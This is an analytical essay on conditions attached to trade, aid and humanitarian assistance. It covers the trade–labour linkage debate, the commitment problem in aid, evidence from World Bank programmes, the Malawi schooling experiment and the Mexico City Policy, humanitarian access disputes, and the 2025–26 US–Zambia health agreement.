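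Critics of linkage rely on a principle from the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen, who showed that hitting two targets generally takes two instruments. A government that sets a tariff to maximise national income will get the distribution of income it wants only by luck, so it needs a second instrument, such as a tax. They infer that one institution shouldn't try to promote both trade and labour standards. Arvind Panagariya reaches a similar conclusion from the theory of market distortions, arguing that if labour standards are too low, a government should correct them directly and leave trade free.

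Barry and Reddy reply that Tinbergen was counting instruments, not institutions, and that one institution can use two instruments or two institutions can coordinate theirs. The ILO could define and monitor the standards while market access supplied the incentive the ILO lacks. Panagariya's advice is useful to a government that already wants better standards, but linkage is meant for governments that don't want them enough.

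Barry and Reddy worry that paying such governments to improve standards, without any penalties, would tempt some of them to let standards slip first, or to exaggerate the cost of improving them, so that they would be paid more. Rewards alone would also cost rich countries more than a mixture of rewards and penalties, so those countries would be less likely to keep paying them.

They also draw on work by the economist Spagnolo about agreements that no outside authority can enforce. Suppose, using invented numbers, that breaking a trade agreement would gain a government 4 now and lose it 10 in future cooperation, while breaking a labour agreement would gain it 7 and lose it 3. If the agreements are separate, the government keeps the trade agreement and breaks the labour one. If its partners treat the two as a single agreement, breaking both gains 11 and loses 13, so the government keeps both.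 The threat of losing trade cooperation is larger than the trade agreement needs, and the excess is enough to protect labour standards too.

Barry and Reddy say that, seen this way, linking issues can never make agreements harder to enforce. That holds only if negotiators can keep the issues separate when the surplus is too small. If the government stood to lose 7 rather than 10 in future trade, it would still keep a separate trade agreement. But it would gain 11 and lose 10 in total by breaking a joint agreement, so trade would collapse along with labour standards. Bhagwati's caution therefore has some basis, even if that basis isn't Tinbergen's principle.

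Lieberwitz (2006), in *Linking Trade and Labor Standards*, supports linkage but criticises the proposal. She expects that even a partly successful scheme would leave multinational companies paying very low wages, with inspectors too weak to stop them. She would make trade conditional only on workers' right of association, above all the right to form unions, so that workers could fight for the rest themselves. This condition is also more practical, because a government can stop obstructing unions more easily than it can deliver a given wage.

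### Who pays, and who makes the rules?

The remaining objections are about fairness and power. Workers in poor countries might lose their livelihoods while shoppers in rich ones paid slightly more for shirts. Critics add that linkage burdens the citizens of one country to satisfy the preferences of another. Barry and Reddy respond that decent working conditions matter morally and are more than a foreign preference, but they agree that poor countries shouldn't bear the burden alone. Rich countries would have to contribute money, technical help or better access to their markets, and answer for the conduct of their own firms abroad. Barry and Reddy would reject the scheme without this burden sharing.

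Rohini Hensman, a labour activist who supports linkage and contributed a commentary to the book, objects that trade sanctions can punish the wrong people. Suppose every exporter in a country treats its workers well, but workshops that produce for the home market don't, and the government refuses to act. Sanctions would first hit the exporters and their workers, who have done nothing wrong, and might not affect the guilty workshops at all. She would instead fine the government and spend the money on remedying the violation, for example by taking children out of work and paying for their schooling. Barry and Reddy answer that trade incentives are likely to be more powerful, and that the workers whom a weaker scheme fails to protect are victims too. This defends the overall result, but it doesn't give the exporters' workers a reason to think the punishment is just.

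Critics also call linkage blind to context and politically imperialistic. Europe's factories widely violated basic labour standards during its industrial revolution, and rich countries now ask poorer ones not to do the same. Barry and Reddy would require every country to outlaw slavery and child prostitution, but let other requirements rise with a country's level of development. States would negotiate the rules and could decline to join. Since a government may not represent its workers or minorities, each state would also have to consult people at home, and people could complain to the scheme about its rules. Hensman objects that lower requirements for poor countries would condone violations of basic rights. Barry and Reddy reply that choosing not to punish a country doesn't mean judging its conduct acceptable.

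Finally, critics say that linkage is unworkable because trade rules forbid discrimination between countries and poor countries would never agree to it. Barry and Reddy note that members can change the rules, which already contain exceptions, including special treatment for developing countries. They also see a possible bargain in which poor countries accept labour conditions and rich countries open their markets.

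They conclude that an acceptable scheme would not be imposed on anyone, and that it would follow transparent rules, share its burdens, take account of different views within each country and adapt its demands to circumstances. They sketch an agency run jointly by the ILO and the World Trade Organization. Countries would report on their progress about every two years, and a committee including states and workers' organisations would review the reports. Anyone could complain to a tribunal, which could recommend money and technical help, order a plan of action or, as a last resort, call for other countries to withdraw trade preferences.

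These features make the scheme fairer but less effective at influencing the governments that most need to change. Barry and Reddy expect it to begin as an optional agreement, with countries complying partly because they chose to join. A scheme that attracted only willing governments would change little, just as an aid condition changes nothing when the recipient would have met it anyway. Larger rewards would attract reluctant governments, but Barry and Reddy admit that on the substantivist view very large incentives may amount to coercion.

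### Does the right to refuse include the right to set any condition?

In "The Ethics of Political Linkage", another commentary in the book, the philosopher Robert Goodin discusses the test of appropriateness. Many people think that a state may attach any condition it likes to trade because it has no duty to trade at all. Lawyers express this reasoning as the principle that the greater power includes the lesser. The eighteenth-century jurist Vattel similarly argued that a ruler who may forbid foreigners to enter may also admit them on whatever terms he pleases.

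Goodin gives the example of early social contract theorists who defended slavery by arguing that a soldier may kill his enemy in battle, so he may spare him in return for becoming his slave. But the soldier has a right to kill only in self-defence, and he loses it once his enemy is beaten. He may require the enemy to lay down his weapons in return for being spared, because that serves self-defence, but enslaving him does not. Goodin concludes that a condition is permissible only if it is "germane", meaning relevant to the purposes for which the provider holds its power. He borrows the idea from American constitutional law, where courts apply a similar test to building permits.

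Goodin's main example is the American ban on trade with Cuba. In 1960 the United States demanded compensation for property that Cuba had nationalised. Goodin considers this demand germane to trade, since trade is an exchange of property and taking without paying is its opposite. By 1996 the United States was also demanding a change of government, through an Act of Congress, and he thinks this serves no plausible purpose of trade policy. Labour standards pass his test. We allow trade because it makes people better off, and labour standards stop traders from gaining at the expense of the workers who made the goods.

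Goodin's argument repairs part of the one Nozick attacked. Williams tried to derive a duty from the purpose of medicine, and Nozick could ask why that purpose should bind a doctor. Goodin starts from the purpose of a power, and a government holds its powers for public purposes in a way that a barber doesn't hold his scissors.

However, Goodin's test depends on how broadly we describe the purpose. If trade policy exists to improve welfare, someone could argue that removing a dictator who impoverishes his people is germane too, and Goodin doesn't explain what falls outside welfare. Barry and Reddy describe the purpose even more broadly. They argue that governments control trade partly to keep their citizens from becoming complicit in slavery, and partly so that citizens can act on their moral reasons to protect other people's vital interests. Almost any humane demand would pass the test under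 the second purpose. The test has more force when a law or mandate states the purpose narrowly. Even then, as Goodin says, passing it shows only that a condition is permissible, and the condition may still be foolish.

### What any provider should be able to answer

Four questions about fairness remain after these arguments: whether the recipient already has a claim to the good, who suffers if the partner refuses, whether the provider may use this power to demand this particular thing, and whether the partner had a say in the rule. A condition can be fair in one of these respects and unfair in another, as the health agreement between the United States and Zambia shows.

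The United States had paid for most of Zambia's HIV programme, and patients who start antiretroviral drugs need them for life. Zambia therefore has a fairly strong claim to advance notice and time to find other money, though perhaps not to permanent American funding. If Zambia's government had refused the terms, its patients would have suffered far more than its ministers. Humanitarian agencies try to avoid such cases by giving aid according to need alone, but most government donors have not committed to doing so.

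The leaked memo suggests that Washington made treatment depend on access to minerals, though its ambassador denied this. If it did, it was using its control over health money to seek something that health doesn't require. Its request for health data is harder to judge, because a donor needs some data to know whether its drugs reach patients, but the request could go well beyond that.

Zambia did better on having a say, since its government bargained for months and reportedly got better terms than its neighbours. But the patients whose treatment was at stake took no part in the negotiations. A government can accept a risk on its own behalf, but it is less clear that it can accept one for patients. A vote in parliament would only partly help, because people who depend on HIV drugs are a minority of voters.

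## Do conditions on aid change conduct, and what do they cost the people the aid is for?

A donor that threatens to stop paying for a country's HIV drugs has to be willing to do so. If the health ministry refuses the condition, its patients still need the drugs, so a donor who cares about the patients has a good reason to keep paying. The ministry can predict this and may not believe the threat. The difficulty of making a threat believable when carrying it out would hurt the one who makes it is called the commitment problem.

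In his classic paper "The Samaritan's Dilemma" (1975), the economist James Buchanan describes a Samaritan who prefers to help no matter what the other person does, so the other person has less reason to help himself. Buchanan thought the Samaritan would often do better to refuse help now so that recipients make more effort later, but that people in rich societies had grown too soft to refuse.

### Why would a government believe the threat?

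Suppose a donor offers to fund a country's clinics if the government first reforms them. The government reforms or refuses, and the donor then sees its choice and pays or withholds the money. In this invented example, the money is worth 30 to the government, but reform would take away political support worth 10 because some of its allies would lose their jobs. The donor cares about what the money does for patients, which is worth 100 in reformed clinics and 50 in unreformed ones.

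| What happens | Worth to the donor | Worth to the government |
|---|---|---|
| The government reforms and the donor pays | 100 | 20 |
| The government refuses and the donor pays | 50 | 30 |
| The government refuses and the donor withholds | 0 | 0 |

Solving such a game starts with the last move. If the government has refused, the donor gets 50 by paying and nothing by withholding, so it pays. The government foresees this and expects 20 from reforming and 30 from refusing, so it refuses, and the donor gets 50. If the government had believed the threat, it would have expected nothing from refusing and would have reformed, and the same money would have done twice as much for patients.

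Withholding makes sense for the donor only if it gains something by it. It may gain a reputation that makes other governments take its threats seriously, worth R. It may also do some good by spending the money elsewhere, worth A. If B0 is again what the aid achieves without cooperation, the donor withholds only if

R + A > B0

With R = 20 and A = 0, the donor would cut off a prestige project with a B0 of 10 but not the clinics, where B0 is 50. HIV drugs might have a B0 of 90, so the donor's reputation would have to be worth more than four times as much before anyone should expect it to stop supplying them. The threat is therefore weakest for the aid that matters most. A donor that convinces a government it will stop lifesaving drugs probably either values its reputation very highly or cares less about the patients than it claims.

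The government may reform even if it isn't certain that the donor would withhold the aid. If it thinks the donor will withhold with probability w, refusing is worth 30(1 − w) on average and reforming is worth 20, so it reforms once w exceeds a third. In general, w has to exceed the government's loss from the reform divided by the value of the aid. A threat that the donor probably won't carry out can therefore be enough to win a minor reform, such as publishing the clinics' accounts. No threat to withhold the aid will win a reform if ministers would lose more from it than the aid is worth to them, which could easily be the case if the reform might lose them the next election.

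The economist Jakob Svensson applied the dilemma to foreign aid in *When is foreign aid policy credible* (2000). In his model, donors give partly according to need, so a government that reduces poverty can expect less aid later. This gives it little incentive to help the poor, even when aid has no conditions. Conditions could partly solve this, but only if the donor can commit to enforcing them. One of his remedies is to hand part of the aid budget to an international agency that is less averse to poverty than the donor. Because such an agency cares less about the people the aid is for, it would withhold money where the donor would give in.

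*Why Conditional Aid Does Not Work* (Svensson, 2003) gives a reason for the failure that has less to do with kindness. Donors usually commit money to a country first and decide later whether to pay it out. By then the money has no other obvious use, so A is close to zero. Officials may also want to spend it because an agency that leaves money unspent risks a smaller budget next year. *The institutional economics of foreign aid* (Svensson, 2006) cites research at Sida, the Swedish aid agency, where only 2% of the staff interviewed said that promotions depended on how a person's past projects had performed. Many of Sida's country departments paid out as much as 40% of the year's money in the last two months.

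His solution is to make countries compete. Suppose the donor commits 300 to three countries together instead of 100 to each. If one refuses to reform, its share can go to the other two, where it might do 60 worth of good, compared with 50 in the unreformed clinics. The donor would therefore rather move the money, which makes the threat believable even if the donor has no reputation to protect. Competition also helps the donor tell bad luck from lack of effort, since a fall in world coffee prices would set back all three countries. But patients in the losing country would lose the aid. Competition would also fail for the HIV drugs, because R + A would be 80, which is less than the B0 of 90.

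### Did World Bank loans make governments reform?

During the 1980s, donors began to pay for policy changes as well as for roads and dams. Dollar and Svensson (2000), in *What Explains the Success or Failure of Structural Adjustment Programmes?*, examined 220 reform programmes that the World Bank supported with loans in 67 countries between 1980 and 1995. The Bank's evaluation department, which reports to its board rather than its management, had judged whether each programme's reforms, such as freer trade, took place. Of the 182 programmes with nearly complete data, it judged 36% to be failures.

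Political factors were the best predictors of whether a programme succeeded. Elected governments ran half of the successful programmes but only a third of the failed ones, and failed programmes were associated with almost three times as many government crises. With other factors at their averages, a newly elected government had about a 95% chance of success, while an unelected leader who had been in power for 13 years had about 65%. Political factors alone predicted the right result three times in four, only a modest improvement on the 64% accuracy of guessing that every programme would succeed.

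The Bank's own actions seemed to matter much less. Successful and failed loans were similar in size and carried an average of 45 and 44 conditions respectively. The Bank's staff spent about 50% more time supervising the failed loans, but this may be because loans in trouble needed more attention. To account for this, Dollar and Svensson used differences in staff time that came from factors such as a country's population, which affected how much attention a loan got but apparently not whether it succeeded. After this correction, neither preparation nor supervision had a measurable effect on success.

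These results are weaker evidence against conditions than they first appear. The corrected estimates are too imprecise to rule out a fairly large effect of staff time. Dollar and Svensson also made no such correction for the number of conditions. If the Bank set more conditions for governments it distrusted, the extra conditions could have had some benefit even though the averages are similar. And since every programme in the study came with a conditional loan, the data can't show how many of these governments would have reformed without one, as Dollar and Svensson acknowledge. Their study does make it hard to believe that a 46th condition would have made a reluctant government reform.

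The World Bank's payments fit the commitment problem well. In the 1980s the Bank approved four adjustment loans to Zambia, worth $212 million in total. Its evaluators judged three of them failures, yet the Bank cancelled less than 2% of the money. Svensson (2003) also found no relation, across about 200 programmes, between the share of the promised money that the Bank paid out and whether the government carried out the reforms.

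The best-known example comes from the aid economist Paul Collier, who wrote in 1997 that Kenya's government had promised the World Bank the same agricultural reform four times in fifteen years, each time taking the money and then reversing the reform. Dollar and Svensson also name Kenya among the countries where donors backed a series of mostly failed programmes. Ivanova and colleagues (2001) found that only 56% of IMF programmes from 1992 to 1998 were completed.

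### When have conditions worked?

Governments have sometimes met the conditions on their aid. *The failure of aid and adjustment policies in sub-Saharan Africa* uses a bargaining model to predict that governments will usually break conditions without penalty unless somebody compensates the people who lose from the reform, or the reform visibly works. Uganda, Mauritius and Ghana did compensate the losers, and the donors' recommendations proved credible. This fits the game above. If compensation cut the political cost of reform from 10 to 3, the government would reform as soon as it saw a one-in-ten chance of losing the money.

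The European Union's offer of membership is probably the strongest case of a condition changing conduct. Schimmelfennig and Scholtz (2008) studied 36 countries near the EU from 1988 to 2004 and found that democracy advanced where the EU offered membership in return for political reform. Lesser rewards, such as partnership agreements, had no reliable effect. Membership is very valuable to a country, and the EU can easily delay it because the delay doesn't interrupt services such as health care. However, the EU may have offered membership to countries that were already becoming more democratic, and statistical controls can only partly account for that.

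Carnegie and Marinov (2017) avoided this problem by using the rotating presidency of the Council of the European Union. Former colonies received more EU aid when their old colonial power chaired the Council while the budget was being drawn up. The rotation doesn't depend on how those countries behave, so the extra aid was close to random. Human rights and democracy improved after it arrived, then slipped back once it ran out. Carnegie and Marinov credit the conditions attached to the aid. That is plausible, but the money and the conditions arrived together, so their method can't separate the effects of the two.

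A condition can also help a government that already wants to reform. Dollar and Svensson compare such a condition to joining the World Trade Organization, which makes it harder for the next minister to give in to an industry that wants protection. A government might accept a loan condition to convince investors that its new policy will last. But if a third of programmes fail and the money usually arrives anyway, investors learn little from a government's signature.

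Some economists conclude that donors should stop trying to buy reform and should support governments that are already reforming. Barder favours long-term, predictable aid to countries whose policies are likely to benefit the poor. This avoids the commitment problem, since the donor never has to threaten anyone. But it leaves out people who live under bad governments, and Svensson points out that few very poor countries have the institutions such donors look for. In practice, the quality of a country's government has generally had only a weak effect on how much aid it gets, though the trend has been improving, according to a workshop outline from ECPR, a European association of political scientists.

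Conduct can also change without any threat from a donor. In the early 1990s Uganda's central government sent primary schools a grant for their running costs, largely with donors' money, and the World Bank helped to monitor the scheme. Reinikka and Svensson surveyed 250 schools and found that only 13% of the money had reached them between 1991 and 1995, although the central accounts looked healthy. Local officials and politicians had taken most of the rest. The government responded by publishing each transfer in the newspapers, so that head teachers and parents knew what to ask for. By 2001 schools were receiving about 80% of what they were due, and Svensson credits the newspaper campaign with a significant part of the improvement.

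### What did the school condition do to girls who left school?

When a government refuses a condition, the harm to its people is hard to separate from the effects of other events in the country. The Malawi experiment described earlier gives much clearer evidence, because Baird and colleagues chose at random where to impose the condition. The condition applied to 506 girls in 46 areas, while 283 girls in 27 areas received money without it and 1,495 in 88 areas received nothing. A girl who lost a month's money for missing school could earn payments again later.

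The schooling gains described earlier were modest. According to teachers' reports, girls under the condition stayed enrolled about half a term longer on average, over the programme's six school terms, than girls who got nothing. Girls under the condition also scored 0.14 standard deviations higher in English. The condition seems to have worked best in the first term of the year, when food is scarce and malaria peaks.

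The smallest conditional payment, 5 dollars a month to the girl and her parents together, raised enrolment as much as larger ones did. Without the condition, the programme would have had to pay the parents more than 10 dollars a month for the same effect.

Baird and colleagues nearly reached the opposite conclusion about enrolment, because the girls' own reports suggested that unconditional money kept more of them in school. Attendance registers showed that some of these reports were false. Among girls who received nothing but said they were enrolled, 17% had not attended at all that term. The condition roughly halved this false reporting, perhaps because those girls knew that someone was checking, while unconditional money left it unchanged. A donor relying on the girls' reports would have chosen the less effective scheme for keeping them in school.

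The condition did worst on marriage. The table covers the smaller group of girls whose teachers the researchers also interviewed, and shows their situation in early 2010, just after the payments ended.

| What the family was offered | Girls out of school | Married, among girls out of school | Married, among all girls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% | 47% | 20% |
| Money if the girl attended school | 31% | 51% | 16% |
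| Money with no condition | 40% | 25% | 10% |

Girls who were still in school almost never married, so a payment could delay marriage either by keeping a girl in school or by supporting her after she had left. The condition worked only in the first way. After adjustment for differences between the groups, it kept about 6 more girls in every 100 in school. Since about half of the girls outside school married, this would prevent about 3 marriages, too few for a study of this size to detect. Unconditional money also reached the 40 girls in every 100 who had left school. They married at about half the rate of girls who had left school without it, which meant roughly 9 fewer marriages per 100 girls.

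The comparison among girls who had left school is less reliable than the rest, because the payments could have changed which girls left. But about the same share left with unconditional money as with no money. Each extra dollar a month that parents received without a condition also lowered their daughter's chance of marrying by 1.7 percentage points, which suggests that the money was the cause. Some parents were apparently marrying off daughters they couldn't afford to keep, and the condition stopped the money just when a family was most likely to do this.

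For every 100 girls, setting the condition instead of giving the money freely meant about 6 more in school, but also about 7 more who had married and 10 more who had been pregnant. The condition's advantage in English came from girls of 15 and under, while unconditional money did most to prevent marriage and pregnancy among older girls. A programme could therefore set the condition for younger girls and drop it for older ones.

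The choice looks less stark in the long run. The gains from unconditional money faded because many of the girls married and had children as soon as the payments stopped. The money had mostly delayed their marriages rather than prevented them. Still, children born to them during the programme were taller for their age, so the money may have left a lasting benefit.

The same programme suggests that conditions don't always fail those who are worst off. In a separate comparison, Baird and colleagues studied girls who had left school before the programme began, and offered to pay them only if they went back. Of those offered payment, 61% reported returning, against 17% of similar girls without an offer. More than two years after the payments ended, the girls who had been offered them still had more schooling and fewer marriages and births. None of the girls in this comparison received unconditional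 money, so nobody knows how much of the effect was due to the condition. But the condition didn't shut them out, because many of them could still meet it.

### What happened when clinics refused an American condition?

In Zomba, a girl's own conduct decided whether her family was paid, but a woman who gets her contraceptives from a charity has no such control over the charity's funding. Since 1984, Republican presidents have applied the Mexico City Policy to foreign organisations that receive American aid, and Democratic presidents have lifted it. The policy requires these organisations to promise not to perform or promote abortion as a method of family planning, even with other donors' money. An organisation that refuses loses its American aid, including the money that pays for its contraceptives.

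When President George W. Bush restored the global gag rule in 2001, it had a much larger effect on countries that relied more on American family-planning aid. Bendavid, Avila and Miller (2011) used this difference to study 261,116 women in 20 African countries. According to *The impacts of the global gag rule on global health*, a review of research on the policy, the odds that a woman reported an abortion rose 2.55 times as much in the heavily exposed countries as in the others. The use of modern contraception also grew more slowly there. Comparing changes instead of levels removes the effect of any fixed difference between the two groups of countries, such as religion.

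Brooks, Bendavid and Miller (2019) extended the comparison past 2009, when President Obama lifted the rule. While the rule was in force, abortions and pregnancies rose in the more exposed countries and contraceptive use fell. These changes reversed after he lifted it, as we would expect if the rule had caused them. *Potential Impacts of Roe v. Wade repeal on Sexual and Reproductive Health* describes both the pattern and its reversal.

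The likely explanation is that clinics lost money and supplied fewer contraceptives, so more women became pregnant without wanting to, and some of them had abortions. A study of Ghana by Jones, which *Population Policy* describes, found that rural women were more likely to have an abortion when the rule applied, and traced this to a shortage of contraceptives. Evidence from Matlab in Bangladesh also supports this explanation, since abortion rates fell in villages that received a family-planning programme, relative to villages that did not.

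This evidence is weaker than that from the Malawi experiment. Women often conceal abortions from survey interviewers, which would distort the results if their willingness to report them changed at different times in different countries. Exposure is also measured by country, so it can't show whether a particular woman's clinic lost its grant. And a new president changes many policies at once. The Bush administration, for example, also began a huge HIV programme, which could have affected the exposed countries differently from the others. The reversal after 2009 makes a coincidence less likely, but it doesn't rule out some other policy that also came and went with the party in power.

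The total amount of aid may have mattered less than who could deliver it. The review cites an unpublished study of 151 developing countries by Asiedu, Nanivazo and Nkusu, which estimated that family-planning aid fell by only 3% to 6% in the Bush years. A donor can give the money to another organisation within months, but that organisation may have no nurses or vans in the villages the first one served. Being able to move the money also makes the threat easy to believe, because officials who expect to fund someone else don't feel they are abandoning the patients, even if that is roughly what happens.

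MSI Reproductive Choices, a British charity that refuses the condition, lost $15 million after President Trump restored the rule in 2025, according to NPR's *Trump expands policy banning aid to groups abroad that discuss or provide* (2026). The charity closed half of its teams that visit remote communities in Zimbabwe. It estimates that 2.6 million women will have lost access to care, though it has an obvious interest in a high figure.

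If the aid was meant to help people avoid unwanted pregnancies, the evidence suggests that the rule defeated that purpose in the exposed countries. If the rule's supporters also wanted fewer abortions, it seems to have failed to achieve that too. But some of them defend it on different grounds. Elyssa Koren of ADF International, a group that opposes abortion rights, told NPR that the latest expansion ensures American taxes don't fund abortion abroad. Someone who objects to paying for abortion can hold this view regardless of how many abortions occur.

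Since 1973, American law has separately barred the use of foreign aid to pay for abortion as a method of family planning. The Mexico City Policy goes further by restricting what a charity does with money from other sources. Its defenders can argue that an American grant for contraceptives frees the charity's other funds for abortions, much as aid for a highway frees a government's road budget. The point about money is fair, but the same argument would justify controlling almost anything a recipient does.

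In 2017 the first Trump administration extended the rule beyond family planning to other health aid, including money for HIV programmes (Sherwood, Sharp and colleagues, *Mapping the impact of the expanded Mexico City Policy*, 2018). A much larger expansion took effect on 26 February 2026. The rule now covers nearly all non-military aid that the State Department administers, according to *The Mexico City Policy* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Winston Taylor. It binds American charities, international bodies and foreign governments as well as foreign charities, and also restricts work on diversity and what the administration calls "gender ideology". KFF estimates that the expansion could affect nearly 40 billion dollars in 160 countries, according to Roll Call's *‘Mexico City’ policy expansion to affect estimated $40B in aid* (2026).

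The original rule at least concerned reproductive health, the same field as the aid. Now an organisation that delivers food or water could lose its American funding over its teaching materials, which have no bearing on people's need for food or water. Some organisations may be unable to comply even if they want to. Health advocates told Roll Call that the new terms could conflict with laws against gender discrimination in several countries that receive American aid. Where they do, a charity would have to break the law or give up the grant.

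Charities that accept the condition may lose their funding too. *Trump Administration Foreign Assistance Budget Allocation Documents*, published in November 2026 by the advocacy group Public Citizen, reports that the administration intends to withhold or divert nearly all the money Congress approved for family planning abroad. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, which will give Congress more room to raise aid budgets and check how the administration spends them, according to the Center for Global Development's *If the New Congress Restores US Aid Levels, It Must Support Women* (2026). Until then, a charity that stopped discussing abortion to keep its contraceptive programme could still lose the programme. A condition can win cooperation only if partners believe they will receive the aid if they comply and lose it if they refuse.

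## Which conditions do humanitarian agencies accept, and which do they refuse?

Most humanitarian agencies reject the idea of threatening to withhold food, shelter or medical care from people in wars and disasters, but they still set conditions. For example, an agency won't unload flour into a militia's warehouse or send nurses down a road where gunmen are kidnapping them.

Agencies sum up their rules in four principles. Humanity means relieving suffering wherever it occurs. Impartiality means giving aid by need alone, the most urgent cases first. Neutrality means not taking sides in the fighting, and independence means keeping decisions about aid free of anyone's political, military or commercial aims. A surgeon who treats the worst wounds first, whatever uniform the patient wears, is impartial, but she is not neutral if she also gives speeches for the rebels.

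### Why do armed groups let aid through?

The principles also help unarmed aid workers get permission to cross front lines. Nicholas Leader and Joanna Macrae describe this as a deal in their background paper to ODI's *Terms of Engagement*, the report of a May 2000 conference in Geneva. The fighters let aid workers in and accept some responsibility for civilians, and the aid workers promise to stay out of the conflict. The deal is very one-sided because the fighters have all the bargaining power.

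Under the Fourth Geneva Convention, a warring party must let medical supplies for civilians pass, but it may refuse if it has serious reasons to fear that the enemy will divert them or gain a military advantage. If a commander learns that a donor will stop aid convoys whenever his side rejects a ceasefire, he has grounds to treat the convoys as part of the enemy's campaign. He might then also turn back trucks from agencies that made no such threat.

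### Conditions and conditionality

Participants at the Geneva conference tried to distinguish "conditions" from "conditionality", which aid workers often confused. They defined conditions as the circumstances an agency needs in order to work, such as safe roads and freedom to check who gets the food. Conditionality meant using aid as leverage to get something the authorities would not otherwise have agreed to.

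They agreed that humanitarian aid should not be conditional. Conditions break the rule that aid is given according to need alone, and they seldom work, because aid has little influence on fighters' decisions. Threats to withhold aid also lack credibility, since donors rarely act together and agencies are under pressure to deliver.

The distinction is hard to keep in the field. Suppose soldiers are stealing a third of an agency's flour. The agency can leave and come back when it judges that the flour will reach the hungry, or it can announce that it will return once the commander signs a pledge. One worry at the conference was that such demands hand "the keys" to the commander, who can bring the agency back by signing even if the theft continues.

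Participants broadly agreed on what to weigh when deciding whether to stay or leave, including the scale of need, the safety of staff, free access to assess and monitor, and whether the authorities would gain politically without any benefit to the victims. Many thought that greater need justified greater compromise. They disagreed about whether every agency should adopt the same minimum. A common minimum would stop armed groups from playing agencies off against each other, but it would take away each agency's freedom to decide for itself.

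### Liberia and Sudan

In April 1996 militias in Monrovia, Liberia's capital, looted aid agencies' offices, stores and vehicles. In their existing code, the Principles and Protocols for Humanitarian Operation, the agencies had called on the factions to respect aid workers and their property and to let the workers reach civilians. After the looting, international charities adopted a stricter Joint Policy of Operation. They would provide only life-saving aid and bring in as few things worth stealing as possible.

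ODI's background paper calls the charities' withdrawal that year a rare example of unity, but it soon broke down and never included the United Nations. Agencies also found it very hard to separate life-saving aid from other aid. Seed, for example, won't feed a family this week, but without it they may starve next year. Full programmes returned after elections in 1997 ended the war, so it is hard to tell whether the restrictions had changed the factions' conduct. *The Politics of Principle* (Leader 2000) compares Liberia with Sudan and lists this lack of a counterfactual among the problems with its method.

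In 1995, the UN's relief operation in southern Sudan and the main rebel movement signed the Ground Rules. The rebels promised to respect the Geneva Conventions and the rights of children, to protect relief workers and not to interfere with the aid. Agencies could suspend work in a place where fighters threatened staff or took the food. Most of these conditions were related to the aid, but the agencies had little power of their own to enforce them. A 1996 review of the operation found that access rose and fell with the pressure donor governments put on the warring parties.

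In 2000 the rebels set conditions themselves. Their relief wing told charities to leave unless they signed a memorandum giving the relief wing more control over the charities' work. Eleven refused and left. The European Union's aid office would not fund charities that signed, while the United States took a different position.

### Yemen and Afghanistan

The UN's World Food Programme (WFP) found in 2018 that food aid in northern Yemen was being stolen. It asked the Houthis, the armed movement that governs the area, to let it register recipients by their fingerprints and similar data, but they objected to handing the data over. In June 2019 WFP suspended food aid for about 850,000 people in the capital, but kept feeding malnourished children and pregnant or nursing women. It resumed the aid two months later, when the Houthis promised to cooperate.

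The registration then stalled. In December 2023 WFP paused its general food distributions across the north, partly because it was short of money and partly because nearly a year of talks had failed to settle which families should have priority. WFP's condition was very closely related to feeding people, but it still failed, and the families who lost their rations had no say in the decision.

In December 2022 the Taliban ordered charities in Afghanistan to stop employing women. Several of the largest, including Save the Children and the Norwegian Refugee Council, suspended much of their work. They argued that male staff could not properly reach women and girls, because men there are often forbidden to speak to women outside their families. Other charities continued working because more than 28 million Afghans needed aid that winter.

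Within weeks the Taliban made exceptions for health care and some education, and several charities restarted those programmes. But the Taliban kept the order, and in April 2023 they extended it to the UN. The suspensions may have helped win the exceptions, though the Taliban also had their own reasons to want clinics open.

The Geneva conference had discussed this problem more than twenty years earlier. Its report lists a demand for equal access for women and men among the grey areas, because people could see it as either political or humanitarian. Much depends on whether the agency needs what it demands in order to deliver aid. If only women can find out which widows are hungry, an agency needs the right to employ women in order to feed widows. A demand that the Taliban reopen girls' secondary schools may be just as justified, but a food agency can do its work even if the schools stay closed.

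### When should an agency leave?

The argument for suspending aid is that aid given under bad conditions can defeat its own purpose. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières left the refugee camps around Goma, in what was then Zaire, because organisers of the Rwandan genocide controlled the population there and used the aid to rebuild their strength. It left North Korea in 1998 because it could not freely check who was getting help. Staying in Afghanistan without female staff could likewise help the Taliban run a system in which women eat last.

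However, when an agency leaves, the people who lose the aid are rarely those who broke the rules. If soldiers take a quarter of the food meant for 100,000 people, the rest still feeds 75,000. Leaving is better only if the stolen food, perhaps by helping an army keep fighting, does more harm than feeding those 75,000 people does good. That may have been true at Goma. But according to ODI's background paper, agencies rarely evaluate systematically what would happen to people with and without aid, so many decisions to leave or stay are based on guesses.

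### What did the United States ask of Zambia?

The American health agreements with African countries pay for long-term treatment as well as emergencies. Donors have generally felt freer to attach political conditions to long-term aid than to emergency aid, but the 1.3 million Zambians on HIV treatment depend on aid as heavily as people in an emergency do.

The dispute began over a related condition in May 2025, when the American ambassador to Zambia, Michael Gonzales, cut $50 million in aid for medicines because thieves were stealing donated drugs and, he said, the government would not stop them. He wept as he announced the cut. According to WYSU's *Why this U.S. ambassador cried at a press conference* (2025), he knew it would hurt "the poor family in rural Zambia whose baby gets malaria".

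That November the Trump administration proposed a five-year health agreement. A draft of it, the *Memorandum of Understanding* between the governments of the United States and Zambia (2026), leaked in March. Its conditionality clause would have immediately ended the agreement and all its funding if the two governments failed to agree on a separate "Bilateral Compact" by 1 April 2026, or later abandoned the compact over non-compliance. Zambia would have had 90 days to fix other breaches, such as withholding audit data, before any penalty.

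The clause did not mention mining, but the compact did cover it, according to *Zambia’s Draft Memorandum of Understanding With the U.S. Government*, an analysis by Health GAP, the campaign group that released the draft. *U.S. Hints at Pressure On Zambia to Trade Health Aid for Minerals* (Nolen, 2026) reported that the compact would require major changes in how Zambia governs its minerals, and that Washington wanted to end what it saw as China's privileged access to them.

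According to the State Department memo on withholding aid, which Nolen also obtained, American officials suspended the health talks in December because Zambia was not engaging on minerals. They later told Zambia that they would cancel a plan to relieve it of hundreds of millions of dollars in debt payments, and within days the mines minister agreed to discuss preferential access. The memo's writers were arguing for more pressure, so they had reason to exaggerate how well it had worked. Debt relief is also easier to withhold than medicine, because withholding it doesn't immediately interrupt anyone's treatment.

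Gonzales (2026) denied any such link in a farewell speech on 30 April and promised that the United States would not leave Zambians without HIV drugs. S&P Global reported that four days later Zambia's foreign minister, Mulambo Haimbe, objected to the American position that a health agreement should depend on a minerals deal.

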